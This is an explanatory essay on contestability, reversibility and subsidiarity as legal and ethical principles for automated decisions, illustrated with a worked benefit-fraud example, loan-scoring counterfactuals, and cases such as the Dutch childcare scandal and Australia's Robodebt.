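# Contestability, reversibility and subsidiarity as principles for automated decision-making

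## Automated decisions and the three principles

An automated decision is one in which a computer system determines an outcome for a person, with or without a human step along the way. Banks use automated decisions to refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and governments to grant or stop benefits. The system may use artificial intelligence or just a list of rules written by people. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection inside the EU's own institutions, counts both as automated decision-making.

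People who want to limit automated decisions often appeal to one of three principles, which were not designed to work together. Contestability is the affected person's effective power to challenge a decision on its merits before someone who must respond and can change it. It comes from due process, the rules that require an authority to follow a fair procedure. Reversibility is the degree to which anyone can undo a decision and its consequences after it takes effect, and it belongs to the law and ethics of correcting errors. Subsidiarity holds that a decision belongs at the lowest level competent to make it, with higher levels supporting the lower ones rather than replacing them. It comes from Catholic social teaching and EU constitutional law.

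### From data to a stopped payment

Suppose a benefits agency pays a claimant €1,000 a month. The agency holds data on her declared income, her rent, who lives at her address and how often she has sent in a form late. A model uses this data to calculate a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1. Her score is 0.83, which is above the agency's cut-off of 0.80, so her payment stops the same day.

Most automated decisions about people use data to compute a score, compare the score with a cut-off, and apply a consequence. Where the rules are simple, a yes-or-no test replaces the score. Every step leaves room for error or choice. The data may be out of date or belong to somebody else. The score is easy to misread. If the model is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 claimants who score 0.83 have cheated and 17 have not, and the agency cuts off all 100. Many scores are less informative and only rank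 claimants, so a score of 0.83 means only that a claimant is riskier than one who scores 0.70.

The cut-off is a policy choice because it depends on how the agency weighs two harms. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm of stopping an honest claimant's money, and M the harm of paying a dishonest one. Stopping the payment does less expected harm than continuing it when pM > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(H + M). A cut-off of 0.80 therefore fits an agency that thinks a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud. If the agency thought it was nine times as bad, the cut-off would be 0.90 and the claimant would still have her money. Data can't determine this ratio, so whoever at the agency set the cut-off at 0.80 also chose the ratio, perhaps without noticing.

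In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), a comparison of national legal systems, Ferrari Zumbini calls this the anticipation of discretion. Her example is a hospital waiting list. An official used to weigh age against severity for each patient, but now the authority must fix the weights in advance for all future patients. The authority must also decide in advance what each score triggers, and a score of 0.83 could just as well have triggered a phone call.

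The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision concerns. The agency is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the personal data and is legally responsible for the decision. If the claimant complains, a reviewer looks at the case again, who may or may not have the power to restore the payment. A software firm may well have built the model, but the agency remains responsible. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022), in *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, would attribute each decision to the operator, meaning whoever controls the system's risks and also benefits from running it, and would not let the operator disown a decision merely because a machine produced it. For public authorities, Ferrari Zumbini finds that the legal systems she compares largely agree that the responsible official answers for the decision as if he or she had made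 it in person.

### Written rules and learned models

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three ways that software can reach a result like the claimant's. An agency can translate hand-written rules into software. It can train a model to copy judgments that humans used to make informally, as with programs that grade essays the way past graders did. Or it can use a computer to find patterns in old records that predict something, such as an unpaid loan, and act on the predictions. The second and third methods both produce learned models, whose rules nobody wrote down. The claimant's case combines a predictive model, which produces the score, with one hand-written rule, the cut-off.

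People can read hand-written rules, but these rules still go wrong. Programmers misread the policy or fill its gaps with their own guesses, and forms have no field for circumstances their designers didn't foresee. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention an assessment for state-funded home care in which the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

Software can also keep applying a rule after the law behind it has changed. In Australia, job seekers who miss appointments or fail to search for work collect demerit points, and those who persist lose one week's payment, then two weeks', then the payment altogether. The statute used to oblige officials to impose the penalty once they found persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion instead, which required them to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. Nobody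 updated the computer system, so it went on cancelling payments automatically, as designed, under the old rule. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their income support this way before the department ordered a pause in July 2024. Another 45 automated cancellations followed after the pause. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, found the cancellations unlawful.

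In the best-known case involving a learned model, the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of inaccuracy. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model adjusted itself from experience without programmers writing the changes, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authorities suspended payments to parents whom the model selected, and when the parents asked which document was missing or wrong, officials refused to explain. Amnesty also blames harsh repayment rules and rigid readings of the law, which did much of the damage, so the affair is weak evidence about learned models alone. Even a readable rule would not have helped parents much if officials had refused to tell them what it said.

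### The person who signs

In a variant of this case, a caseworker sees the score of 0.83 on a screen with a recommendation to stop the payment, and clicks to confirm. This is assisted automation, or decision support, whereas in full automation the payment stops without any human step.

Whether a human has made a decision depends on what the caseworker could know and do. Amnesty International reported in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that a civil servant in the Dutch system had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why the score was high. A person who sees only a score can hardly test the suspicion behind it. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated when people accept an output mainly because a system produced it, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Where staff rely heavily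 on recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. It also wants welfare systems to pass unclear cases to a human, for instance when income records conflict with what a claimant declared.

A caseworker who reads the file, calls the claimant and sets aside the software's score has made her own decision, even though the software started the case. The claimant may be unable to tell whether the caseworker did this or just accepted the score.

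Stopping a benefit payment is an automated decision whether the system acts alone or an official rubber-stamps the result. Many legal rules depend on whether a decision is solely automated, meaning that no human plays a meaningful part, so controllers have a reason to point to the human in the process. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which has used an algorithm to help detect benefit fraud for about five years, told the magazine Big Issue that a member of staff always makes the final decision on fraud or error. Even if that is true, claimants can be harmed earlier, because the money stops near the beginning of an investigation and the final decision comes at the end. Stevens's *Risky business*, an article for welfare advisers, reports that claimants flagged as a high fraud risk have gone without their benefit for months. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much the algorithm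 contributes. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the chair of a parliamentary committee urging departments to be open about where they use machine learning.

### One claimant, three principles

For the claimant with the score of 0.83, contestability means that she can dispute the suspicion of fraud with someone who must answer her and can restore the payment. Reversibility concerns how much of the damage since the stop the agency can undo if she is right. Subsidiarity concerns whether the agency should have handled the case at all, since a local office that knows her might have been competent to do so without a national model stopping her money.

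An agency can do well on one of these principles and badly on another. Suppose a claimant appeals, gets a proper hearing and wins after five months. The agency pays her the missing €5,000, but her landlord evicted her in the third month, and the back payment does not get her flat back. She could fully contest the decision, but much of the harm could not be undone. Amnesty International describes debts, forced evictions and divorces among the Dutch families. The government announced a fixed sum in compensation in 2021, which can pay off a debt but cannot restore a household that has broken up.

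British benefit suspensions are easier to reverse than to contest. An official can undo a suspension, at least a short one, by lifting it and paying the arrears. But Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that claimants cannot formally challenge a suspension, because it is not a decision to close the claim.

Distance is a separate problem. An agency could hear every appeal and restore wrongly stopped payments within a day, but still be 300 kilometres from the claimant. Its model may have treated her one-off insurance payout as hidden income, a mistake her local office could have cleared up in a minute. Moving the decision to that office would fix this but might make other things worse. A caseworker who knows her may also dislike her, and if she can't appeal the local office's decision, she is stuck with it.

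Contestability and reversibility are independent principles, but one can affect how much the other matters. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell lists irreversible consequences among the grounds on which an operator should offer human review. On that reasoning, the case for letting people contest a decision is stronger when the decision is harder to undo.

### Why the rules sit in data-protection law

Europe's best-known general rule on automated decisions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that had much of the same substance but was weakly enforced. The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to erasing it. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *The European Union general data protection regulation*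 (2019), contrast it with the American approach, under which organisations may generally use data unless a law forbids it. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground before it handles personal data. It must have a specific purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires, and keep the data accurate enough for it. People can ask to see their data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Independent authorities enforce these rules and can impose very large fines.

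Under the GDPR, the claimant is a "data subject", the agency is the "controller", and a software firm that handles her data on the agency's instructions is a "processor".

Hoofnagle and colleagues distinguish privacy, which preserves a sphere of private life, from data protection, which concerns whether organisations use data fairly and with due process. Data protection therefore extends to decisions, because stopping a benefit is a use of data, and usually the one that the claimant feels. An agency could collect her records lawfully and store them securely, yet still treat her unfairly by what it does at 0.80.

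The fit is imperfect, though. Correcting an income figure in a file does not by itself restart a payment. Article 22, the GDPR's special rule on automated decisions, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Much of the software in use supplements human judgment and so appears to fall outside the rule, as Hoofnagle and colleagues note.

In the doctoral thesis *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, Bringas Colmenarejo (2025) asks why automated decisions should carry duties to inform and explain when equivalent human decisions do not. The same question arises for contestability, reversibility and subsidiarity, which may only reduce mistakes or may protect a judgment that humans must make themselves.

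Suppose caseworkers wrongly cut off 100 honest people for every 1,000 payments they stop, and the model wrongly cuts off only 20. If the principles exist to reduce mistakes, the case for a human reviewer gets weaker as the model improves, and a second machine might one day hear the appeal. But perhaps taking away someone's livelihood calls for a non-delegable judgment, one that the responsible officials must not hand to a machine. Then even a record of zero errors would not justify letting the model decide. Ferrari Zumbini reports that democratic legal systems currently reject the idea of removing public decisions entirely from human judgment, but that is compatible with either view, since lawmakers may just not trust the machines yet. It is also unclear what would count as handing over the judgment, because the agency's officials did exercise judgment when they chose 0.80, though they did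 so once for all claimants and knew nothing about this one.

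## What makes a decision contestable

The officials who chose the cut-off never looked at individual claimants, so a claimant whose case the model gets wrong needs someone to examine it. Contestability is her effective power to challenge the decision, and it requires several conditions, all of which must be met. The agency must notify her of the decision and give her intelligible grounds for it, meaning both the reasons and the data behind them. She must have standing, the legal entitlement to bring a challenge. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome and a duty to answer her argument. If she is right, there must be a remedy.

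### Taking the conditions away

Suppose her score came to 0.83 because the model counted a one-off insurance payout as undeclared income. She is honest and has a letter from the insurer to prove it. If every condition holds, she sends the letter, a reviewer agrees that the payout was not income, and the agency restores her €1,000 a month.

If the agency sends no notice, she finds the money missing from her account and may lose weeks thinking her bank is slow. She does find out eventually, but a job applicant whose CV was rejected by a filter may not learn that there was a decision at all.

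If the claimant is told of the decision but not its grounds, she can only protest that she is honest, which a dishonest claimant would do too. She doesn't know that the payout matters, so she doesn't send the insurer's letter. Telling her the score doesn't help, and a reason such as "undeclared income" helps little unless she can see which income the agency means. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, treats this last problem as a separate failure from secrecy, because the person has an explanation but no evidence to test it against.

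Without standing, a claimant can know everything about a decision and still get no hearing. An agency might tell her that a suspension is not formally a decision, a difficulty British claimants face. Rules on standing also determine whether a charity can bring the case for her, or whether fifty claimants with insurance payouts can bring a joint case.

A reviewer without power, like the helpline worker, can agree with everything in the insurer's letter but only add a note to the file. A reviewer who has power but no duty to answer the objection can rerun the model, get 0.83 again and write back that the decision stands. The software worked as designed, but nobody considered whether an insurance payout is income.

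The remedy can fail even after she wins. Stewart's example is a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. The benefits agency could similarly restore her payment without correcting its data, and the model might then flag her again next month.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the resolved cases, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Four of the cases without evidence involved detailed explanations, and all four failed. Stewart warns that these numbers almost certainly reflect selection, since lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. The coding is also somewhat circular, because in borderline cases Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system,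 and people who can do that tend to have better cases anyway. The figures show that lawsuits stall when challengers can't get evidence, but not how many more people would win if they had it.

### Explanation, objection, oversight and recourse

Several other protections, including explanation, are easy to confuse with contestability. The claimant can learn from an explanation why the agency stopped her payment, but even a clear explanation may give her no way to challenge the decision if she thinks it was wrong.

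People can also object in advance to the use of their data. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, points out that a person who objects under the GDPR challenges the processing, sometimes with a simple veto, whereas a person who contests a decision challenges its outcome. The claimant could have objected to fraud scoring before anyone scored her. Now that her payment has stopped, she mainly wants the agency to use her data correctly.

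General oversight concerns the system as a whole. An auditor might find that the fraud model is well calibrated and treats men and women alike, but the claimant would still have no money. Winning her case would not show that the model was bad, either. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) classify questions about the whole system as questions of justification. They argue that developers and the organisations using a model have to show that it is reliable, because ordinary people can't be expected to evaluate it.

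Recourse is what a person can change about her own situation to get a different outcome next time. Someone seeking recourse takes the past decision as given and cooperates with the decision-maker, whereas someone contesting a decision suspects it was wrong, and the decision-maker may prefer that she never finds the error. Information that works well for one purpose can be useless for the other.

### A loan refused by one point

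Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 50:

score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments

An applicant earns €32,000, and the bank's file contains three missed payments. Her score is 64 − 15 = 49, so the bank refuses the loan. It sends her a counterfactual explanation, which states how changing some inputs would have changed the result. The bank writes that she would have got the loan with €500 more income, which is true because 65 − 15 = 50.

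But the applicant missed only one payment. The other two belong to someone with the same name. Her correct score is 64 − 5 = 59, so she would have qualified even with €4,500 less income. The bank's explanation gave her recourse but did not reveal her ground for challenging the decision. If she works extra shifts to earn the €500, she will get the loan next time with a score of exactly 50, but the false record will still lower her score by 10 points, the equivalent of €5,000 of income.

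The bank could instead have told her, just as truthfully, that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 54 and got the loan. That would probably have made her ask which payments the bank meant. Software that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change that flips the result, but it isn't obvious whether €500 is a smaller change than one missed payment. Designers of recourse also prefer changes that people can make. The applicant can raise her income but can't undo a missed payment, so a method built to give good recourse will tend to leave out her payment history, which is where the mistake is.

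Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might expose the error, but only if it happens to concern the incorrect figure. They think the bank should simply show applicants their records and ask them to confirm that the information is correct. For the loan applicant, this would take one line on a form.

A decision can have many true counterfactuals, and Huang and Grote worry that organisations will choose the ones that suit them. Checking for discrimination is also laborious, because characteristics have to be tested in combination as well as one at a time. A rejected job applicant might not have got an interview if only her race or only her sex had been different, even though a white man with the same CV would have got one. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 ways, alone or in combination.

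Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a caseworker to help. Stewart proposes a similar system with a limit of 50 queries, and imagines a 58-year-old woman whom a hiring system rejects because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer would then have to justify the difference. The loan applicant could query the bank's model in the same way even if the bank kept its file secret. She would enter an income of 32 and one missed payment, get a score of 59, and know that the bank had used different data.

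### Narrow and broad definitions

Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable if the person subject to it receives information on which she can base a demand to have it reviewed, corrected, rerun or revoked. She need only have enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. For simplicity, they assume that no human makes the final decision.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, take a much broader view of contestability. In their view, it protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by ensuring that humans can intervene, as part of a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and those who control the system. Contestability applies throughout the system's life, including its design, and extends to people the system affects only indirectly.

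The narrow definition helps in working out what a bank should disclose. But a claimant with a complete file and nobody to send it to would have contestability in this sense and still be unable to get her money back. Huang and Grote accept that she also needs legal safeguards, but treat them as background conditions. The broad definition makes these safeguards central, but it includes so much that an agency could consult the public, monitor its model and hire outside inspectors without ever hearing her case. The six conditions keep Huang and Grote's focus on one person and one past decision, and add a procedure through which she can act on the information.

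### Four grounds of challenge

The loan applicant contested the decision because the data was wrong, but there are other grounds for contesting one. Even if she did miss three payments, the bank may have applied its rule wrongly, for example if its policy counts only payments missed in the past two years but its software counts them all. The rule itself may be unjust, for example if it deducts ten points for living in a poor district. A reasonable rule, correctly applied, can also misjudge an exceptional case, such as an applicant who missed her payments while she was in a coma.

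It matters which of these grounds the applicant argues, because a reviewer may have the power to act on one but not another. A clerk who can correct a file, for example, usually can't abolish a rule. The ground also affects who needs a remedy. If the software counts old payments by mistake, the bank owes a correction to everyone affected, whereas the applicant who was in a coma needs an exception only for herself.

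Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose probability of repaying, p(x), is above some threshold τ, where x stands for their true characteristics. The lender doesn't know p and may not know x, so it uses an estimate, p̂, and the characteristics on file, x̃, and approves applicants if p̂(x̃) > τ. Its decision can be wrong because the file is wrong, the estimate is wrong, or x leaves out something important.

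Common explanation methods are weak at showing that any of this has happened to a particular person. Under the loan formula, the bank refuses someone with €32,000 and approves someone with €32,500 and the same payment history. If people this similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual that conflicts with a correct intuition like this shows only that there is an error somewhere near the person. They reach similar results for two other popular methods, including LIME, which approximates a model around one person with a simple linear formula. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which is suspicious, but the refusal could still be right.

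Explanation methods reveal wrong data only by chance. Showing people their files works better, and so does letting them test corrected values. If an applicant can prove that she missed only one payment, and the bank's formula then gives 59, a result that qualifies for approval, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own formula.

Wrong application is easy to define when there is a written rule, and an explanation may reveal it by showing that a payment was wrongly counted. A learned model has no written rule to misapply, so the nearest equivalent is a bad estimate for the person concerned. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest training many equally defensible models and comparing their answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 models are wrong, so a model picked at random had at least a 40% chance of getting her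 case wrong. She can point to this disagreement without understanding any of the models. It seems enough to trigger a review, though perhaps not to reverse the decision by itself. Agreement among the models would prove little if they had all learned from the same bad records.

Explanations can be more useful for challenging unjust rules. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant has good grounds for a challenge if changing only her race would have changed the result. She still needs a moral or legal argument that race should not count, but that is easy to supply. A challenge is harder when the model uses a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, because changing her recorded race might then change nothing. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude ethical objections, so their negative results don't settle how useful explanations are for such challenges.

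In an exceptional case the decisive fact is usually missing from the model, even a very good one, so no explanation of the model can reveal it. Of the 100 benefit claimants with a fraud score of 0.83, 17 are honest. The agency applies its threshold correctly to all 100, and no explanation of the score will separate the 17 from the 83. Only new evidence, such as the insurer's letter, can do that. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if predictions make the best use of the available evidence, adding more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, nobody has a model that can calculate how much an insurer's letter should lower a fraud score, so the claimant has to argue for the reduction.

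### Contesting as argument

Sarra thinks argument is the essence of contesting. The word comes from the Roman *litis contestatio*, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute that a judge then had to decide. Sarra accordingly reads the right to contest in Article 22(3) of the GDPR as a right to make a reasoned case, bring evidence and get a judgment from someone who is not on the other side. On this reading, the right requires more than a chance to express an opinion or a qualified employee's check that the system worked properly.

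Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on what the parties disagree about, so nobody can decide it in advance. A loan applicant who disputes the number of missed payments needs a list of them with dates. One who disputes a penalty for living in a poor district needs the bank's reasons for imposing it, and a technical account of how the software applies the penalty would not give her those.

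Sarra also doubts that a machine could assess the challenge, because statistical methods rely on general patterns and a challenge concerns one person's situation. This argument was stronger in 2020, when automated decisions were mostly classifications. A language model can now read the insurer's letter and reply to the point about income. Anyone who still wants a human reviewer needs another reason, such as that a person should be accountable for the result.

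Few claimants could make a case like this alone. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. In a separate online experiment about loans, participants rated the process as fairer when they were given explanations and the chance to appeal. Such ratings are relevant to whether people will accept automated decisions, which Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes from whether the decisions are accurate. But an appeal that never changed anything might also improve the ratings, so they don't show whether anyone has effective power.

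### Contestability by design

An agency can't easily add all this after it has built a system. If nobody stored the data and the version of the model behind the score of 0.83, a reviewer can't reconstruct the decision, and the claimant has nothing specific to argue against. Contestability by design means planning for challenges from the start. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and identified five features of contestable systems and six practices for developing them.

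Features that make a decision contestable include built-in safeguards, controls for staff to correct a result, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. One safeguard is to run each case through a second, independent system and send it to a person if the results differ. Reviewers would need the authority to change decisions, and they would need information beyond what the software gave them. The organisation could also publish appeals so that people with similar complaints could find one another.

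The practices include testing, monitoring, outside oversight and debating the model with affected people before anyone uses it. Such debate suits challenges to an unjust rule, which a single appeal may be too small to change. Appeals are still needed, because a claimant who falls ill after a workshop could not have raised her case there. Alfrink and colleagues also warn that consultation can be done only for show. They assembled their framework from other people's proposals, and Alfrink, Keller and colleagues acknowledged in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024) that little of this knowledge had yet been evaluated with practitioners.

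### Detailed rules or open standards

Lawmakers who want a right to contest must also decide how precisely to write it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should have an individual right to contest in addition to regulation of whole systems. They describe four archetypes of this right, which differ in whether the law sets detailed rules or open standards, and in whether it concentrates on procedure or also establishes substantive rights.

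A detailed rule might require the bank to show the applicant her file within seven days and answer her within thirty, while an open standard would require it to give her a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Either could be combined with a substantive right, such as the right to a decision based on accurate data. Without such a right, the bank might follow the procedure perfectly and still keep the two false payments in her file.

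Detailed rules seem best for disputes about wrong data. These disputes are about facts, there may be thousands of similar ones, and an applicant without a lawyer can tell whether a thirty-day deadline has passed. Exceptional cases need a more open standard, since nobody can list them beforehand. But under such a standard the bank first decides what is fair, and the applicant may have to go to court to find out if it was right. A sensible law could combine the two, with fixed deadlines and disclosure duties alongside a general duty to consider any relevant argument.

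### Gaming and delay

Organisations often resist disclosure because they fear that people will game the system. Huang and Grote accept that people who understand a model can manipulate what it measures, and that already privileged people are better placed to do so. This is a serious concern with a fraud model, because if the agency reveals that late forms raise the score, cheats will send their forms on time.

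Yet most challenges do little to help people cheat. An applicant who proves that she missed one payment has only made the bank's data more accurate. People need to know what to change next time to game a system, and recourse tells them, so the objection counts more against recourse and unlimited queries than against challenges to past decisions. The objection has some force in exceptional cases, where people can invent stories, but a reviewer can ask for proof. For fraud detection, Stewart would have licensed representatives, rather than claimants, test the model. Stewart also points out that companies could cheat by programming a system to behave well only during tests.

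Delay is harder to avoid, because a decision that took a computer a second may take a person an hour to review. Requiring some evidence of error before a full review would help, as long as people can get that evidence. An agency that keeps its grounds secret and then rejects complaints for being vague makes challenges impossible. Letting people check their data before the decision would often take less work than reviewing the decision afterwards.

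Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. But any loan officers who replaced the software might be slower and no easier to challenge. A better reply is that challenges also save money. According to *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article on government use of AI, a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many others. In Australia, a successful early challenge to the outdated penalty rule could have spared most of the people the rule affected, if someone had then corrected the software.

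## What it takes to reverse a decision

A claimant who wins her challenge gets her benefit back, but she may still owe rent and still appear in other organisations' files as a suspected cheat. "Reversal" can mean several things, and an agency can achieve one of them without the others. (Role-reversibility, the idea that people who judge others should be open to the same judgment themselves, is a different matter.)

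### Four kinds of reversal

Cancelling the decision is usually the easiest part of reversing it. An official changes an entry in a database, and the claimant is again entitled to €1,000 a month.

Restoring a claimant's position means making her as well off as if the agency had never stopped her benefit, and paying arrears only partly achieves this. If she borrowed €2,000 at 3% a month to get through five months without benefit, she paid €300 in interest, which her €5,000 of arrears doesn't cover. Some laws require agencies to compensate people for such losses, but if she lost her flat, the agency may be unable to get it back for her even if it compensates her.

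Other organisations may also hold copies of the decision. Suppose the agency told the housing office, which ended the claimant's rent subsidy, and a debt collector, who told a credit bureau. Cancelling the original decision changes none of these records unless someone informs each recipient and each recipient acts. The decision can also affect later models. If the agency trains next year's fraud model on this year's terminations, her case is included as an example of fraud, and deleting her file after training does not change the model. One wrong case among thousands hardly affects the model, but if the agency has treated every insurance payout as hidden income, the next model will probably repeat the mistake.

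Withdrawing the system that made the decision protects other people from the same error but does not help this claimant. Conversely, the agency can compensate her in full and leave the system running. Withdrawal can also fail. In Australia, 45 people lost their payments automatically after the department had ordered a pause.

### Time, cost and spread

How far a decision can be undone depends partly on how quickly someone acts. Some harm builds up evenly, such as €1,000 of missed income each month, but some happens all at once, such as an eviction. Restoring the claimant's benefit a week before her eviction helps her far more than restoring it a week after, though the arrears are almost the same.

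Many reversals are possible in principle but too expensive for anyone to attempt, such as reopening ten years of cases that involved a faulty model. Reversal also becomes more expensive as copies of the decision spread. If an agency sends a decision to three organisations and each passes it to three more, there are 12 copies outside the agency, and after one more round there are 39.

Before a Canadian federal department launches an automated decision system, it must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* bases the level partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. An earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described a scale from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible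 and perpetual". Duration and reversibility usually go together, but not always. A night in a police cell is brief but irreversible, while a false entry in a register might last thirty years and still be easy to delete.

Rating whole systems also misses differences between the people they affect. A claimant with €10,000 in savings can wait five months for her arrears and lose little, but the same decision can make a claimant with no savings homeless.

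### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have an argument for preferring choices that can be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed it for decisions about wild land. Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. Damming it is worth 100, while leaving it wild has a 40% chance of turning out to be worth 200 and a 60% chance of turning out to be worth 20. Leaving it wild is therefore worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92 on average, so a government that must make a permanent choice today should build the dam.

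But suppose the government can wait a year, at a cost of 10, for a survey that will reveal what the valley is worth. If the valley is worth 200, the government keeps it, and if it is worth 20, the government builds the dam and gets 100. The average is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140, or 130 after the cost of waiting, so waiting is better than building. Without the survey, the best the government could do after waiting would be 100, so the chance to learn adds 40. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on caution, since the government in this example cares only about averages. The government would have no reason to wait if engineers could remove the dam at no cost and the valley recovered at once.

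The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more. All three can be present when an agency stops a benefit. The agency doesn't know whether the claimant is honest, she may lose her home, and her letter from the insurer could settle the question. But if the reviewer only reruns the model, the agency learns nothing and the delay has only drawbacks. The extra value of a reversible decision therefore depends on whether anyone can contest it effectively.

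Unlike in the valley, neither choice here is fully reversible. The agency may never recover money that it pays to a cheat, so it has to compare two losses. It also has more than two choices. *Information and the concept of option value*, a later analysis, finds that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when a developer can build on part of the land. A benefits agency could similarly pay the claimant's landlord and withhold the rest, which might prevent the worst harm at a fraction of the cost.

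### Should a challenge suspend the decision?

Suspending the decision means the claimant's payments continue while a reviewer considers her challenge.

In an illustrative case, an agency terminates 1,000 benefits of €1,000 a month, 10% of them wrongly, and everyone challenges the decision. Review takes three months. If the agency suspends the terminations and keeps paying during review, the 900 ineligible people receive €3,000 each. The agency later recovers 60% of that and loses the remaining €1,200 per person, or €1.08 million in total. In return, 100 eligible people avoid any harm that three months without income would have caused. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful termination does more than €10,800 of harm on average (€1.08 million divided by 100), not counting the missed payments, which the agency would reimburse.

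Let p now be the probability that a termination is wrong, H the harm a wrongful termination does during the review, and c the loss from paying an ineligible person. Suspending the termination is better when pH > (1 − p)c. With p = 0.1 and c = €1,200, this again gives H > €10,800. Anyone who thinks a euro of harm to a poor person matters more than a euro of public money will want a lower threshold.

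Whether H, the average harm from a wrongful termination, is large enough to justify suspending every decision depends mostly on the rare, severe cases. Suppose one in ten claimants whose benefits are wrongly terminated loses her home, a harm of €60,000, and the others suffer €2,000 each. The average is €7,800, so the agency should not suspend every decision. If one in five loses her home, the average rises to €13,600, and the agency should suspend them all. An agency that can tell who is close to eviction could suspend the decision only for them.

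The threshold also depends on who appeals. If 60 of the 100 eligible people appeal but only 180 of the 900 ineligible people do, p rises to 25% among those appealing and the threshold falls to €3,600. Continuing payments during every appeal would weaken this effect, because ineligible people would have a reason to appeal too. Faster reviews are a safer improvement. A one-month review cuts c to €400 and the threshold to €3,600, and fewer people lose their homes while they wait, whichever rule the agency chooses.

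The case for suspension is much stronger when the agency is demanding a debt. If a person really owes €5,000, the agency might lose 2%, or €100, by waiting three months to collect it. With p still at 10%, pausing collection is worthwhile if a wrongful demand does more than €900 of harm. Two of the best-known scandals in automated government involved agencies demanding debts.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme took their annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months out of work and on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government used such averages to wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing money.

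The Robodebt method was unlawful. The government dropped it, cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected, so two kinds of reversal largely succeeded. But by then some people had gone without food or fallen deep into other debts, and some had died by suicide. In the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, a mother writes that her son took his own life in 2019, hours after he received a debt notice. She says the government waived the debt after she reported his death, then used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action, so that cancelling the debt became an obstacle to further remedy.

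Compensation for Robodebt came late. An early settlement provided A$112 million, before a royal commission uncovered more about what had happened. On 23 June 2026, a federal judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

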